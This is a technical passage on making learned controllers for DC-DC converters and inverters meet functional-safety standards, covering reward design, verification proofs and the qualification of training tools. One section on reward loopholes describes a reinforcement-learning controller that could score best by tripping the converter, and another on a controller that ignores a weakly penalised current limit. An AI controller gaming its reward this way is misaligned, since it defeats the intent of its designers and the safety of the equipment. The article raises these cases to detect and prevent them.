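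A manufacturer can still keep a record that links each requirement to the training data or reward term meant to produce the behaviour, and to the tests and proofs that check it. TR 5469 suggests four criteria for the data. Every scenario in the hazard analysis needs matching data, the data must cover the scenario's reasonable variations, there must be enough data, and the results must stay stable under expected input variations. Good data do not guarantee the intended behaviour, so the links to tests and proofs matter most. The link to the code meets the assessors' guide only formally, because every requirement leads to the same file of weights.

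### What engineers can specify for a converter

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes how a network that detects pedestrians can fail because of their clothing, the lighting or the weather. By contrast, a converter's coil current is a single number, and an equation gives its maximum rate of rise.

The 20 A threshold comes from that equation. In a short circuit, the current rises by 4.8 A per cycle. A measurement at the start of one cycle affects the duty cycle only from the next cycle, so the current can rise for two more cycles after a reading just below 20 A. It then reaches at most 20 + 2 × 4.8 = 29.6 A, which leaves 0.4 A for sensor error. The calculation assumes that the supply never exceeds 48 V and that the coil keeps its inductance of one millihenry, so the definition of the operating region should include both conditions. In this case, engineers can turn a system requirement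 into a requirement on the network, which Clavière and colleagues consider usually impossible.

The equations also show whether a requirement is feasible. When the load drops from 10 A to 2 A, the best any controller can do is set the duty cycle to 0. The coil current then falls by 12 A per millisecond, so it takes 0.67 milliseconds to fall by 8 A. During that time, the surplus current puts about ½ × 8 × 0.00067 = 0.0027 coulombs into the capacitor. To keep the voltage rise below 0.6 V, the capacitor needs at least 0.0027 ÷ 0.6 = 0.0045 farads (4.5 millifarads), however the controller is trained.

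A specification for the network might contain these requirements:

| Requirement | Can engineers check it for every input? |
|---|---|
| The duty cycle stays between 0 and 0.8 | Yes |
| The duty cycle is 0 whenever the measured coil current is 20 A or more | Yes |
| The duty cycle stays within 0.005 of the baseline controller's throughout the operating region | Yes, if the baseline is a formula or a table; if it is a solver, usually only at sampled points |
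| After a load step between 2 A and 10 A, the output overshoots by less than 0.6 V | Not from the network alone |
| The output returns to within 0.1 V of 12 V in 2 milliseconds | Not from the network alone |
| The settled output stays within 0.1 V of 12 V at every load and temperature | Not from the network alone |

Each of the first three requirements links a condition on the network's inputs to a condition on its output, so a proof about the network alone can settle it. The other three depend on how the network and the circuit interact over many cycles, so engineers have to analyse the two together.

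A controller can meet one requirement and still fail another. A duty cycle that differs from the baseline's by 0.005 shifts the output by 0.005 × 48 = 0.24 V before feedback corrects any of it, but the last requirement allows only 0.1 V.

A baseline does not guarantee safety either. Clavière and colleagues study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for drones that takes its advice from more than 2 GB of lookup tables. Researchers replaced the tables with 45 small networks that take up about 3 MB. The networks have few inputs and a complete baseline, as a converter network might, but Clavière and colleagues still start from the fact that nobody had proved the networks prevent every collision.

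For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn without examples of correct outputs, TR 5469 suggests comparing the outputs with those of a well-tested alternative. Otherwise, the designer can keep the network from influencing the risk, which moves the network to usage level C.

### An inverter controller trained by reward

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, trained a controller for a three-phase inverter that supplies its own 380 V network. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that rewards some randomness during training to keep the network exploring. The network has six inputs (two voltage errors, two voltages and two currents) and two outputs, which set the inverter's voltage. Two values are enough for three phases because the controller works in a frame that rotates with the alternating current, where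 steady sine waves become constants, labelled *d* and *q*.

The reward is the sum of four penalties:

| Purpose | Penalty | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage growing error energy | *k*₁ · max(0, Δ*V*) | *k*₁ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Track the voltage | *k*₂ · (*e*d² + *e*q²) | *k*₂ = 10⁻³ |
| Discourage overcurrent | *k*₃ · max(0, *i*d² + *i*q² − *I*max²) | *k*₃ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Discourage distorted current | *k*₄ · max(0, distortion in per cent − 5) | *k*₄ = 10⁻⁴ |

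Here *V* is an energy-like quantity equal to half the squared voltage error plus a term for the change in current since the last step. If it never grows, the system is not drifting towards instability. According to Yang and colleagues, penalising its growth keeps the training within stable regions. The weightings make that doubtful. Leaving the current term aside, a voltage error that jumps from zero to *e* adds a penalty of 10⁻⁶ × *e*²/2 for energy growth and one 2,000 times as large, 10⁻³ × *e*², for tracking error.

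The trained "teacher" network has 13,442 weights. The researchers then trained two smaller "student" networks, with 2,687 and 487 weights, to imitate it (distillation). Most recorded data come from steady running, so they gave samples from rapid changes ten times the normal weighting. They also penalised student outputs that would increase *V*. The training data covered steady running and altered component values, and they kept back a load step for testing.

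In simulation, when the load resistance dropped from 200 Ω to 50 Ω, the voltage overshot by 0.91 per cent with the larger student and 0.97 per cent with the smaller one, compared with 2.11 per cent with PI control and 4.69 per cent with MPC. When the load stepped from 100 Ω to 50 Ω with the inductance 20 per cent above nominal and the capacitance 20 per cent below, the overshoot stayed below 1.6 per cent with the students but reached 2.50 per cent with PI and 5.02 per cent with MPC.

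The researchers repeated the 200 Ω to 50 Ω step on a real inverter, where the load rises from about 0.7 kW to 2.9 kW if the resistors are connected in a star:

| Controller | Voltage distortion | Current distortion | Steady-state error | Time per control cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 0.77% | 5.41% | 0.19% | 2.8 µs |
| MPC | 0.83% | 4.04% | 0.54% | 12.1 µs |
| Student, 2,687 weights | 0.56% | 3.26% | 0.39% | 1.2 µs |
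| Student, 487 weights | 0.57% | 3.38% | 0.44% | 1.2 µs |

The students distort the voltage and current less than either conventional controller, but their steady-state error is about twice that of the PI controller. The measured execution times are a poor guide to those in a product, because the controllers ran on laboratory equipment and the two students took equally long despite their difference in size. The paper's estimates for a typical motor-control processor are 6.5 µs for the larger student and 1.1 µs for the smaller one, both well within the inverter's 100 µs cycle.

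### Why a penalty is not a limit

Yang and colleagues describe the overcurrent term as a "soft penalty barrier". The published weightings show how soft it is. The paper doesn't state *I*max, so take 10 A, somewhat above the 6 A peak that a 50 Ω load draws. Now suppose an overload reduces the resistance to 5 Ω. The nominal peak voltage is 310 V, and a current *i* produces 5*i* volts, so the penalty in each step is

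10⁻³ × (310 − 5*i*)² + 10⁻⁵ × (*i*² − 100)

for currents above the limit. It is smallest at *i* = 61.98 A. With no overcurrent term at all, it would be smallest at 62 A. The term therefore lowers the best current by 0.02 A and leaves it at six times the limit.

The paper reports no test with such an overload, and its results tables contain no peak currents. The trained networks may perform better or worse than calculated here, but the reward provides almost no incentive to stay within the limit.

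Raising *k*₃ to 0.24, 24,000 times the published value, would keep the best steady current within 10 A for every resistive load. But Yang and colleagues chose the weightings to keep the total reward in a range where training converges, so such a large change might prevent the network from learning at all. Even if the teacher learned, it would only approximate the best behaviour, and only in situations it had met in training, and the student would only approximate the teacher.

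A hard limit is a calculation that the network's output must pass through. The inverter already has one for voltage, which restricts the output to what the DC supply can produce. Engineers could add another for current. With the study's 1.1-millihenry coil and 100-microsecond cycle, if the current is 2 A below its limit, the voltage across the coil in the next cycle can be at most 2 × 0.0011 ÷ 0.0001 = 22 V, assuming no delay. A few lines of ordinary code can reduce any larger output to that value, and an assessor can trace those lines to the requirement.

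### How a bad specification shows itself

The steady-state error in the inverter study comes partly from the reward. The tracking penalty squares the error, so an error of 0.5 V adds 0.00025 to the penalty at each step, while a dip of 31 V, a tenth of the peak voltage, adds 0.96. Removing the small error therefore barely improves the reward. The students' six inputs also omit the accumulated error, which PI control uses to remove such errors. The reward contained no threshold for steady-state error. If the specification had required a steady-state error below 0.2 per cent, PI would have passed both load steps in the bench test, and both students would have failed them.

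Reward loopholes are harder to spot. All four terms in the inverter's reward are zero or negative, so the network can only lose points. Many simulators would end the run when the overcurrent trip opens, which stops the losses. In a difficult situation, the network may therefore score best by tripping the converter. Engineers can close this loophole by continuing the run with the converter off and penalizing the missing voltage.

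The third symptom is gaps in the sampled conditions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Training placed all objects at random. In 1,000 further random trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, just above the required 60 per cent, and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. Despite a penalty for collisions, it hit the obstacle in 7.6 per cent of trials, within the 10 per cent allowed. A separate team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The vehicle reached the goal in only 57.6 per cent of these and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of its three requirements.

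Random sampling misses corners more easily when there are more inputs. If a converter network has six inputs and engineers draw each one evenly from its range, the chance that all six are in their worst tenth is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A training set of 100,000 samples will probably contain no such case, although that case may matter most in an overload. The engineers have to add these cases deliberately, starting from the hazard analysis.

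The vehicle example also contains two errors. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the team checked only the average, which was 15.9, so many individual runs could still have exceeded 20. The published formulas also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so as written they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of runs. The reported results show that the team tested what it intended, so this is probably a printing error. The same mistake in a reward or a proof would produce a wrong result that looked reliable, so formulas in a specification need independent review as much as code does.

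### Analysing the training as a process

Manufacturers use process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA) to find out how a production step, such as soldering, can introduce faults. TR 5469 recommends it for training too. For a converter network, the analysis might include these entries:

| Step | Possible failure | Effect on the converter | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Nearly all samples come from steady running | Poor response to load steps | Count the samples for each scenario in the hazard analysis |
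| Simulating | The simulated coil keeps its inductance at high current, but the real one does not | Current rises faster than in training | Compare simulated and measured currents near the limit |
| Defining the reward | A limit is missing, has the wrong sign or has too little weighting | The network exceeds the limit | Calculate the reward by hand for several good and bad runs |
| Choosing the random seed | One good result among many poor ones | The next training run gives a worse network | Record the results for every seed |
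| Exporting to embedded code | Training divides currents by 40 A, the product by 50 A | The network receives every current 20 per cent too low | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare |

Simplifications can easily enter a simulator. The inverter study's simulator, for example, replaces the effect of a damping resistor in the filter with one correction factor, calculated at the inverter's normal frequency. However, a load step excites the filter near its resonance, which is at about 1,100 Hz for the published component values. The bench test suggests that the simplification did little harm in that inverter. For a safety function, the manufacturer would have to show that it does little harm across the whole operating region.

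The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so different seeds give different networks. Engineers often train several and keep the one that tests best, which makes its test result weaker evidence that it is safe. If an unsafe network has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such networks passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Imrie and colleagues address this by giving the final checks to an independent team whose plan the developers do not see.

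They also want the development log to contain the network's architecture, the software libraries and the reward function. A converter manufacturer should add the simulator version, the training data, every seed with its result, the constants that scale the inputs, and a checksum of the exported weights. Training on parallel processors may not produce the same weights from the same seed, so the manufacturer has to archive the weights as well as the training details.

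### Whether the training software needs qualifying

IEC 61508 also sets requirements for development tools. The 2010 edition divides them into three classes, which EL-Sayed (2024) explains in *IEC 61508*, a presentation on tool qualification. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the running program or its data. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program.

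Since the weights are part of the safety-related software, the training program and any simulator that generates the training experience are T3 tools. The manufacturer needs evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and has to qualify each new version. Popular training libraries change often, and their developers did not write them for safety work.

The draft third edition may make this easier. According to EL-Sayed, it grades the confidence a tool needs from 1 to 4, depending on the tool's effect on safety and on where its user would detect an error. For a tool that generates part of a safety function and has a safety impact of 2 on a four-step scale, the draft requires no grade if the user can detect errors in the tool's direct output, and grade 2 if the user cannot detect them at all. At an impact of 3, these requirements rise to grade 1 and grade 3. For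 grade 3, the draft highly recommends evidence of how the developers specified and verified the tool, which few training libraries could supply. A manufacturer that thoroughly checks the finished weights therefore has a good case for a lower grade.

Checking the weights is a better use of effort than checking the training program. Unlike a correct compiler, which preserves the meaning of the program it translates and so justifies confidence in its output, a correct training program only reduces the penalty that engineers defined, on the data they supplied. With the inverter's published weightings, a bug-free training program could still produce a controller that ignores the current limit.

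Export tools are much more like compilers, so qualifying them makes sense, but the manufacturer should read the limits of any certificate. Danfoss' *PLUS2B1 Development tools IEC 61508 2010 certificate of version 10.0.x* covers code written in the company's own programming environment but excludes C code developed elsewhere. It would therefore not cover a network that a training library exports as C.

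ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) treats confidence in AI development frameworks separately from confidence in other tools. Its scope explicitly includes an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, so it should also cover a learned controller in a traction inverter if that controller has safety requirements.

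## Proving limits on what the network can do

Some requirements in the specification for the 48 V converter concern only the network, such as a duty cycle of 0 whenever the measured coil current is 20 A or more. For a network of this size, engineers can prove such a requirement for every input in the operating region. A proof about overshoot or settling also needs a mathematical model of the converter.

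### One neuron as four inequalities

Engineers first translate the network into a form that an optimisation solver accepts. Each hidden unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *x* and outputs *u* = max(0, *x*). This type of neuron is known as a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, replace the "max" with linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable β, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If *x* always lies between −2 and 3, the inequalities are

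*u* ≥ 0
*u* ≥ *x*
*u* ≤ *x* + 2(1 − β)
*u* ≤ 3β

With β = 1, the third line becomes *u* ≤ *x*. Combined with the second line, this gives *u* = *x*, and the first line then rules out negative *x*. With β = 0, the fourth line becomes *u* ≤ 0, so *u* = 0, and the second line rules out positive *x*. The four inequalities therefore describe the neuron exactly.

The paper's formula for one neuron is correct, but its general formula for a whole network swaps the upper and lower bounds. In the example, this would change the last two lines to *u* ≤ *x* − 3(1 − β) and *u* ≤ −2β, and no value of *x* could satisfy all four inequalities. A solver looking for an unsafe input would find none, so every requirement would appear proved. Engineers can catch this kind of mistake by also giving the solver a requirement they know to be false.

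### The worst output over a region

The weighted sums between neurons are linear, so the network needs only one yes-or-no variable per hidden unit. The network with 1,313 weights needs 64. The engineer adds the region as further inequalities, for example a measured current between 20 A and 40 A, and uses the solver to find the largest duty cycle. If this maximum is 0, the requirement holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the solver returns the measurements that produce the largest duty cycle. The engineer can run the network on them to confirm the fault, then add similar cases to the training data.

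*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) points out that *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. For 64 neurons that is 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying most of them. They first let every β take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem they can solve quickly. This relaxed problem allows outputs that the network cannot produce. At *x* = 0, for example, the neuron above could have β = 0.4 and *u* = 1.2, although its true output is 0. If even the relaxed maximum respects the limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver fixes one neuron as on, then as off, and repeats the calculation for each case.

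Narrow bounds make this much faster. If *x* stays between −0.2 and 0.3, the relaxed output at *x* = 0 falls from 1.2 to 0.12. A neuron whose *x* never changes sign needs no yes-or-no variable. Engineers can compute the bounds by passing the range of each measurement through the network layer by layer, so a smaller operating region usually gives a quicker proof.

Some limits need no solver. Karg and Lucia add two layers that clip the network's output to a fixed range. For a duty cycle between 0 and 0.8, the layers compute

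max(0, 0.8 − max(0, 0.8 − *u*))

Clamping the network's raw output to the range 0 to 0.8 ensures by construction that the duty cycle meets the requirement to stay within that range. A raw output of 1.1 becomes 0.8, −0.1 becomes 0, and 0.3 stays the same.

Proving that the network stays within 0.005 of the baseline controller is harder when the baseline is an MPC that runs its own solver. Schwan and colleagues showed how to do this for an MPC with a linear model and quadratic costs. At the best solution, each limit either restrains the controller or has no effect on it, so one yes-or-no variable per limit is enough to describe the MPC exactly. A single optimisation can then find the largest difference between the network and the MPC anywhere in the region.

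### A converter network with a proved error bound

Schwan and colleagues applied this method to a DC-DC converter that holds its output at 5 V with a coil current of 0.05 A. Their model has two states, the coil current *i* in amperes and the output voltage *v* in volts. With a duty cycle *d*, the states one control step (100 microseconds) later are

*i*⁺ = 0.971*i* − 0.010*v* + 0.149*d*
*v*⁺ = 1.732*i* + 0.970*v* + 0.181*d*

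The current must stay between 0 and 0.2 A and the voltage between 0 and 7 V. If the converter starts from zero with a duty cycle of 1, the current reaches 0.149 A after one step. A second step at the same duty cycle would raise it to 0.29 A, so the controller must reduce the duty cycle to 0.38 or less.

The baseline for this network is a tube MPC, which plans 20 steps ahead and tolerates any error of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle. It plans with tighter limits than the real ones, so an error can push the converter off the plan but not past a real limit. In one step, an error of 0.1 moves the current by 0.0149 A, so the planned current has to stay at least that far below the 0.2 A limit.

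The researchers recorded the baseline's output at 5,000 states spread uniformly over the region where the tube MPC has a solution. On these samples they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the same size as the 2,751-weight network in the hardware analysis. They then used the solver to find that the network's output never differs from the baseline's by more than 0.073.

Because 0.073 is less than 0.1, the network's error is a disturbance that the baseline already tolerates. In the model, the current and voltage therefore stay within their limits from every starting state in the region, and the converter ends up in a small set of states around its target. The theorem guarantees that the converter settles at exactly 5 V only if the controller switches to a simple linear law once the converter is inside that set.

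The published network clips its output to between −1 and 1, although a duty cycle cannot be negative. This does not affect the proof. The baseline's output is always between 0 and 1, so clipping the network's output to that range cannot move it further from the baseline's.

The network's error uses up most of the tolerance, leaving only 0.027 for every other disturbance. In a step-down converter, for instance, a change in supply voltage acts like a proportional change in duty cycle. A supply change of 8 per cent uses up the remaining 0.027 at the steady duty cycle of 0.338, and a change of only 2.7 per cent does so at full duty. A manufacturer would therefore want a more accurate network or a more tolerant baseline.

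### The controller that ran on hardware

Schwan and colleagues also studied a more compact controller, whose middle layer solves a small optimisation problem with three unknowns. They again used 5,000 samples, training it to imitate an ordinary MPC that has a ten-step horizon and does not account for disturbances. Its largest error is 0.24, at a current of 0 A and a voltage of 6.79 V, close to a corner of the permitted range.

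An error of 0.24 is not enough to prove anything, because this baseline has no stated tolerance. The researchers instead proved that the future cost calculated by the MPC falls at every step when the compact controller controls the converter, so the converter settles. This proof required a harder type of optimisation, because the solver has to minimise the difference between two quadratic costs. That difference can have many local minima, so the solver must also divide up the ranges of the continuous variables.

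The result is also less useful because it does not establish exactly which starting states are safe. The researchers calculated an outer region, beyond which the proof cannot apply, and an inner region in which it does. They describe the inner region as very conservative, but it is the only one that can support a safety case. The proof for the 2×50 network, by contrast, covers the whole region in which the tube MPC has a solution.

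In the hardware test, the compact controller ran at 10 kHz on an inexpensive 80 MHz microcontroller and took 22.0 to 27.5 microseconds per step. At start-up, the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds and stayed within its current and voltage limits.

The paper reports no hardware test of the 2×50 network, which might be too slow for the same chip. At four clock cycles each, its 2,650 multiplications would take 132 microseconds at 80 MHz, longer than the control step. The 2×50 network has the stronger proof, but the hardware evidence is for a different controller, and a manufacturer would need both for the same one.

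### Gaps between the model and the converter

Both proofs are about equations, and a real converter differs from them in several ways. Engineers can account for many of these differences by enlarging the disturbance that the proof has to tolerate, but each difference uses up part of the margin.

The model is linear and describes averages over a cycle. In the 48 V converter, the coil current also rises and falls within each cycle, by 0.9 A at a duty cycle of 0.25 and by up to 1.2 A at 0.5, and its peak is half that amount above the average. A proof that the average stays below 29.6 A therefore still allows a peak of 30.2 A, above the 30 A limit. The proof has to show that the average stays below 29.4 A, which is the limit minus half the largest ripple. A coil that loses inductance at high current is a bigger problem for a linear model. The engineer has to calculate how large the model's error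 can be and treat it as a disturbance, or use a method for nonlinear systems.

The study also covers only one operating point, 5 V and 0.05 A, whereas products have to handle a range of loads. *Flatness-based Neural Network Control of DC-DC Converters* (Tatkare, Topcu and Johnson, 2026) presents a way to train small networks for three types of converter over wide variations in operating point, but training over a range does not prove anything about the network's behavior there. If the load draws a given current, that current is an added term in the equations, and the solver can treat it as one more unknown. If the load is a resistance, it multiplies the voltage, and linear inequalities cannot express the product of two unknowns exactly. The engineer then has to divide the resistance range into narrow bands and prove the limits for each band with enough margin to cover all of it.

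The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the product rounds its numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the effect is usually far too small to matter. With 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, each weight can be off by up to 0.0039. If 50 neurons with outputs of up to 1 feed the output layer, the duty cycle can shift by up to 50 × 0.0039 = 0.195, almost twice the tolerance. The engineer therefore has to run the proof on the rounded weights.

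The solver also rounds, typically accepting a yes-or-no variable within 0.00001 of a whole number. If the bound on a neuron is set to 1,000 when 3 would do, the fourth inequality then lets a switched-off neuron output 0.01. Narrow bounds avoid this, and the engineer should also leave a margin well above the solver's tolerance.

The model also gives the network the true current and voltage rather than sensor readings. If the network's duty cycle changes by 0.2 for each volt of measured output, a sensor that reads 0.1 V too high shifts the duty cycle by 0.02, most of the remaining 0.027. The engineer can treat the sensor error as an unknown between two limits and use the solver to find the worst value. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the same problem differently, by calculating the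 states that a system can reach when the controller does not know its state exactly. Neither approach covers a broken sensor, because its error has no useful limit.

The equations also assume that the duty cycle responds to measurements taken at the start of the same step, but a real controller needs time to calculate, and many converters apply the result one step later. Engineers can include this delay by adding the previous duty cycle to the model as a third state.

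Finally, the equations treat component values as constants, but these values change as capacitors age and coils heat up. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, derive a stability guarantee that holds while the system's parameters vary. Their example has two states and a network with five hidden neurons, and its two parameters vary by up to 5 and 10 per cent. A network's Lipschitz bound limits how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. They calculate that the system stays stable with any network whose bound is at most 1.1, and their trained network's bound is 0.82.

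Two things limit the use of this result for converters. Electrolytic capacitors can lose 20 per cent of their capacitance before the end of their life, so the proof would have to cover a wider range. Talukder and Kumar also assume that the system's equilibrium stays fixed when the parameters change, but in the 48 V converter it moves, because a hot coil needs a higher duty cycle to hold 12 V. They name the case of a moving equilibrium as future work.

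### Lyapunov functions

An engineer who has no baseline to compare with can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity similar to the one in the inverter controller's reward. It is a function *V* of the system's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

*V*(*x*⁺) < *V*(*x*)

If *V* keeps falling, the system cannot drift away or settle into an oscillation. *V* can also give a limit on the current. If every state with *V* ≤ 5 has a current below 30 A, a converter that starts with *V* ≤ 5 stays below 30 A. The future cost that Schwan and colleagues used for the compact controller is a Lyapunov function of this kind.

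Researchers now often train *V* as a second neural network and then check it over the whole region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this with dReal, a solver that works with intervals. For *x* between 0 and 1, the simplest interval calculation puts *x*² − *x* between −1 and 1, although the true range is −0.25 to 0. Halving the interval lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.5, and further cuts bring it closer to 0. The solver keeps dividing the region until the conditions hold in every piece. A separate check uses the linearised system near the target, where the decrease in *V* shrinks towards zero.

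Recent work has made both parts of the task easier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, so engineers only have to prove the decrease. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) runs the checks on graphics processors and demonstrates them on six simulated systems with disturbances. Engineers can also use general-purpose network verifiers, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on one.

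The computation needed for checking grows rapidly with the number of states. Dividing each state's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces to check for two states, but 10¹² for six. Checking is therefore practical for a simple DC-DC converter, but may not be for an inverter with a filter and several control loops.

A controller can be stable even if an attempt to prove it fails. Schwan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Fabiani and Goulart on a simple two-state system. The earlier method could prove full convergence only if the network stayed within 0.0010 of the baseline, and none of the trained networks did. The newer method proved that most of the same networks converge, including some very small ones. An assessor should therefore treat a failed proof as missing evidence, unless the solver has produced a counterexample.

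### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that the converter can be in after a given number of control cycles. It is useful for checking requirements with a time limit, such as returning to within 0.1 V of 12 V in 2 milliseconds. The engineer starts with all the states that a load step can produce and calculates every state that the converter can reach from them 20 cycles later.

Reachable sets can also prove that a limit holds forever. If every state in a set leads to another state in the same set after one step, a converter that starts in the set never leaves it. Karg and Lucia used this test on a system with two state variables and a network of ten hidden neurons. They call the system a double integrator, but the matrix they print describes an undamped oscillator, which is closer to the coil and capacitor of an unloaded converter. They then showed that, from every starting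 state, the system is in a region where the network acts as a stable linear controller after six steps.

Adjusting the network's last layer, without retraining, made the network exactly match a conventional optimal controller near the target. The system settled slightly off target under the original network, but converges to the target under the adjusted one. This adjustment would help with converters, where networks trained to imitate another controller often leave a small steady-state error.

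The exact calculation needs a separate copy of the network for every step. Karg and Lucia's six steps therefore involve at least 60 yes-or-no variables. The network with 64 hidden units would need 1,280 for 20 steps, which may take a solver too long. Many tools instead enclose the set in a simple shape after each step and continue from there. The enclosure is always slightly too large, and over many steps the excess can grow until the tool can no longer prove a limit that the converter meets.

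### Guaranteed stability margins

Control engineers usually measure robustness by gain and phase margins. The gain margin is how much the loop's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra phase lag it can tolerate. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train networks that have a guaranteed disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

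The method uses only the fact that each neuron's output lies between zero and its input, rather than an exact description of the neuron. This leads to a type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle efficiently. After each training step, the method checks the margin and, if it is too small, moves the weights to nearby values that restore it.

In their example, a cart balances the tip of a flexible rod. The required disk size of α = 0.353 means that the loop stays stable when its gain changes by any factor between

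(2 − 0.353) ÷ (2 + 0.353) = 0.70 and (2 + 0.353) ÷ (2 − 0.353) = 1.43

The disk gives a gain margin of about 3 dB and a phase margin of 20 degrees. For a converter whose loop responds up to about 500 Hz, this phase margin corresponds to an extra delay of 111 microseconds, or roughly one control cycle.

The guarantee reduced performance. Out of a possible reward of 4,000, networks without a guarantee scored about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin about 1,500. These results come from simulation, and the researchers calculated the margin for a simplified model in which the rod does not bend.

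Margins are attractive for certification because assessors already know them. They do not bound the current, so a converter would need a separate proof of its current limit. The analysis would also have to account for the duty cycle being restricted to values between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees from dense training data

All of these methods analyse a network's behaviour through its weights. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, rely on the training data instead. If the data are dense enough, and neither the MPC nor the network can change quickly between neighbouring points, the network cannot stray far from the MPC. With *L* for the Lipschitz bound of each controller, *r* for the distance to the nearest training point and *e* for the largest error at the training points,

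error ≤ (*L*MPC + *L*network) × *r* + *e*

The researchers tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They allowed a total error of 0.05, a tenth of the control range, and an error of 0.01 at the training points. The Lipschitz bounds were 3.15 and 3.5, so every state had to be within (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (3.15 + 3.5) = 0.0060 of a training point. Covering the region that densely took 6,417,883 points.

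The network reduced the average computing time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds on a laptop. In 16,000 evaluations, its largest error was 0.00086, below the permitted 0.05, and it broke no limits. The method also works for nonlinear systems, which the mixed-integer proofs of Schwan and colleagues do not cover.

The word "certified" in the title needs some qualification. The network's Lipschitz bound is a proper upper limit calculated from the weights, but the researchers estimated the MPC's Lipschitz constant from 10,000 sampled points and the safe region on a grid. If the MPC's output changes faster between samples than they estimated, the error bound can be wrong there. The guarantee also requires that each state and its nearby training point belong to the same smooth part of the MPC's control law, which dense data alone do not ensure. For a safety function, the manufacturer would have to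 replace these estimates with proved limits.

The amount of data also grows exponentially with the number of states. At 20.73 milliseconds per point, running the MPC on 6.4 million points takes about 37 hours. With the same spacing and six states instead of four, there could be almost 90 billion points, which would take more than 50 years on one processor.

### How large a system these methods can handle

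The published examples are small, but so are many converter controllers:

| Study | System | Hidden neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karg and Lucia, 2020 | 2 states, linear | 10 | Limits hold and the system converges |
| Talukder and Kumar, 2021 | 2 states, nonlinear | 5 | Stable while parameters vary by 5 and 10 per cent |
| Schwan and colleagues, 2022 | 2 states, linear | 100 | Error of at most 0.073, with 0.1 tolerated |
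| Junnarkar and colleagues, 2024 | 2 states, linear | 16 | Margins of 3 dB and 20 degrees |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, 2026 | 4 states, nonlinear | 96 | Error of at most 0.05, if the estimates are right |

Schwan and colleagues measured solving times on a workstation with 32 parallel threads. The times grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, and also rose with a longer MPC prediction horizon. The researchers still describe them as manageable. By comparison, they report that a statistical check of a similar problem took about 500 hours and gave only 99 per cent confidence.

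The number of neurons matters more than the number of states in this method, so a manufacturer should choose the smallest network that performs well enough. Schwan and colleagues recommend adding layers before widening existing ones, because depth adds more flexibility for the same number of neurons.

### What a proof is worth under IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists formal proof as a technique. The value of such a proof depends on whether it covers the network alone or the network together with the circuit.

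A proof about the network alone, such as a proof that it outputs a duty cycle of 0 at 20 A and above, depends only on the weights and the arithmetic. It is as strong as a proof about any other program, provided that it covers the version in the product. Tools often read the weights from the training software, as the one by Schwan and colleagues does. If the exported program scales the current differently, the proof does not apply to the product. The engineer should therefore extract the weights and scaling constants from the final program and run the proof on those.

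A proof that includes the circuit relies on a model of it, which the manufacturer has to support with measurements, just as for a conventional stability calculation. The proof can rule out a design error within the declared region, but it cannot show that the converter stays there.

Whether a proof can replace the techniques that do not work on weights depends on the purpose of each technique:

| Technique | Purpose | Can a proof replace it? |
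|---|---|---|
| Structural test coverage | Find behaviour that no test has exercised | Yes, for the proved limit |
| Static analysis | Find faults without running the program | Yes, for the proved limit |
| Tracing requirements forward | Show where the design meets each requirement | Partly: each limit leads to a proof, but not to particular weights |
| Coding standards | Prevent common programming mistakes | Partly: a proof detects a bad weight only if it breaks the limit |
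| Limits on module size and complexity | Keep the design understandable and changes local | No |

For the techniques marked "yes", a proof is a better reason than most for omitting a highly recommended technique because, unlike a conventional coverage test, it covers every input. But the proof applies only to behaviour specified in the requirements, so the manufacturer should limit the safety claim to the proved requirements and assume that the network may do anything they don't rule out.

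The solver only checks the weights, so it is a T2 tool and easier to qualify than a training program. An engineer can gain more confidence by repeating the proof with a second solver that uses a different method.

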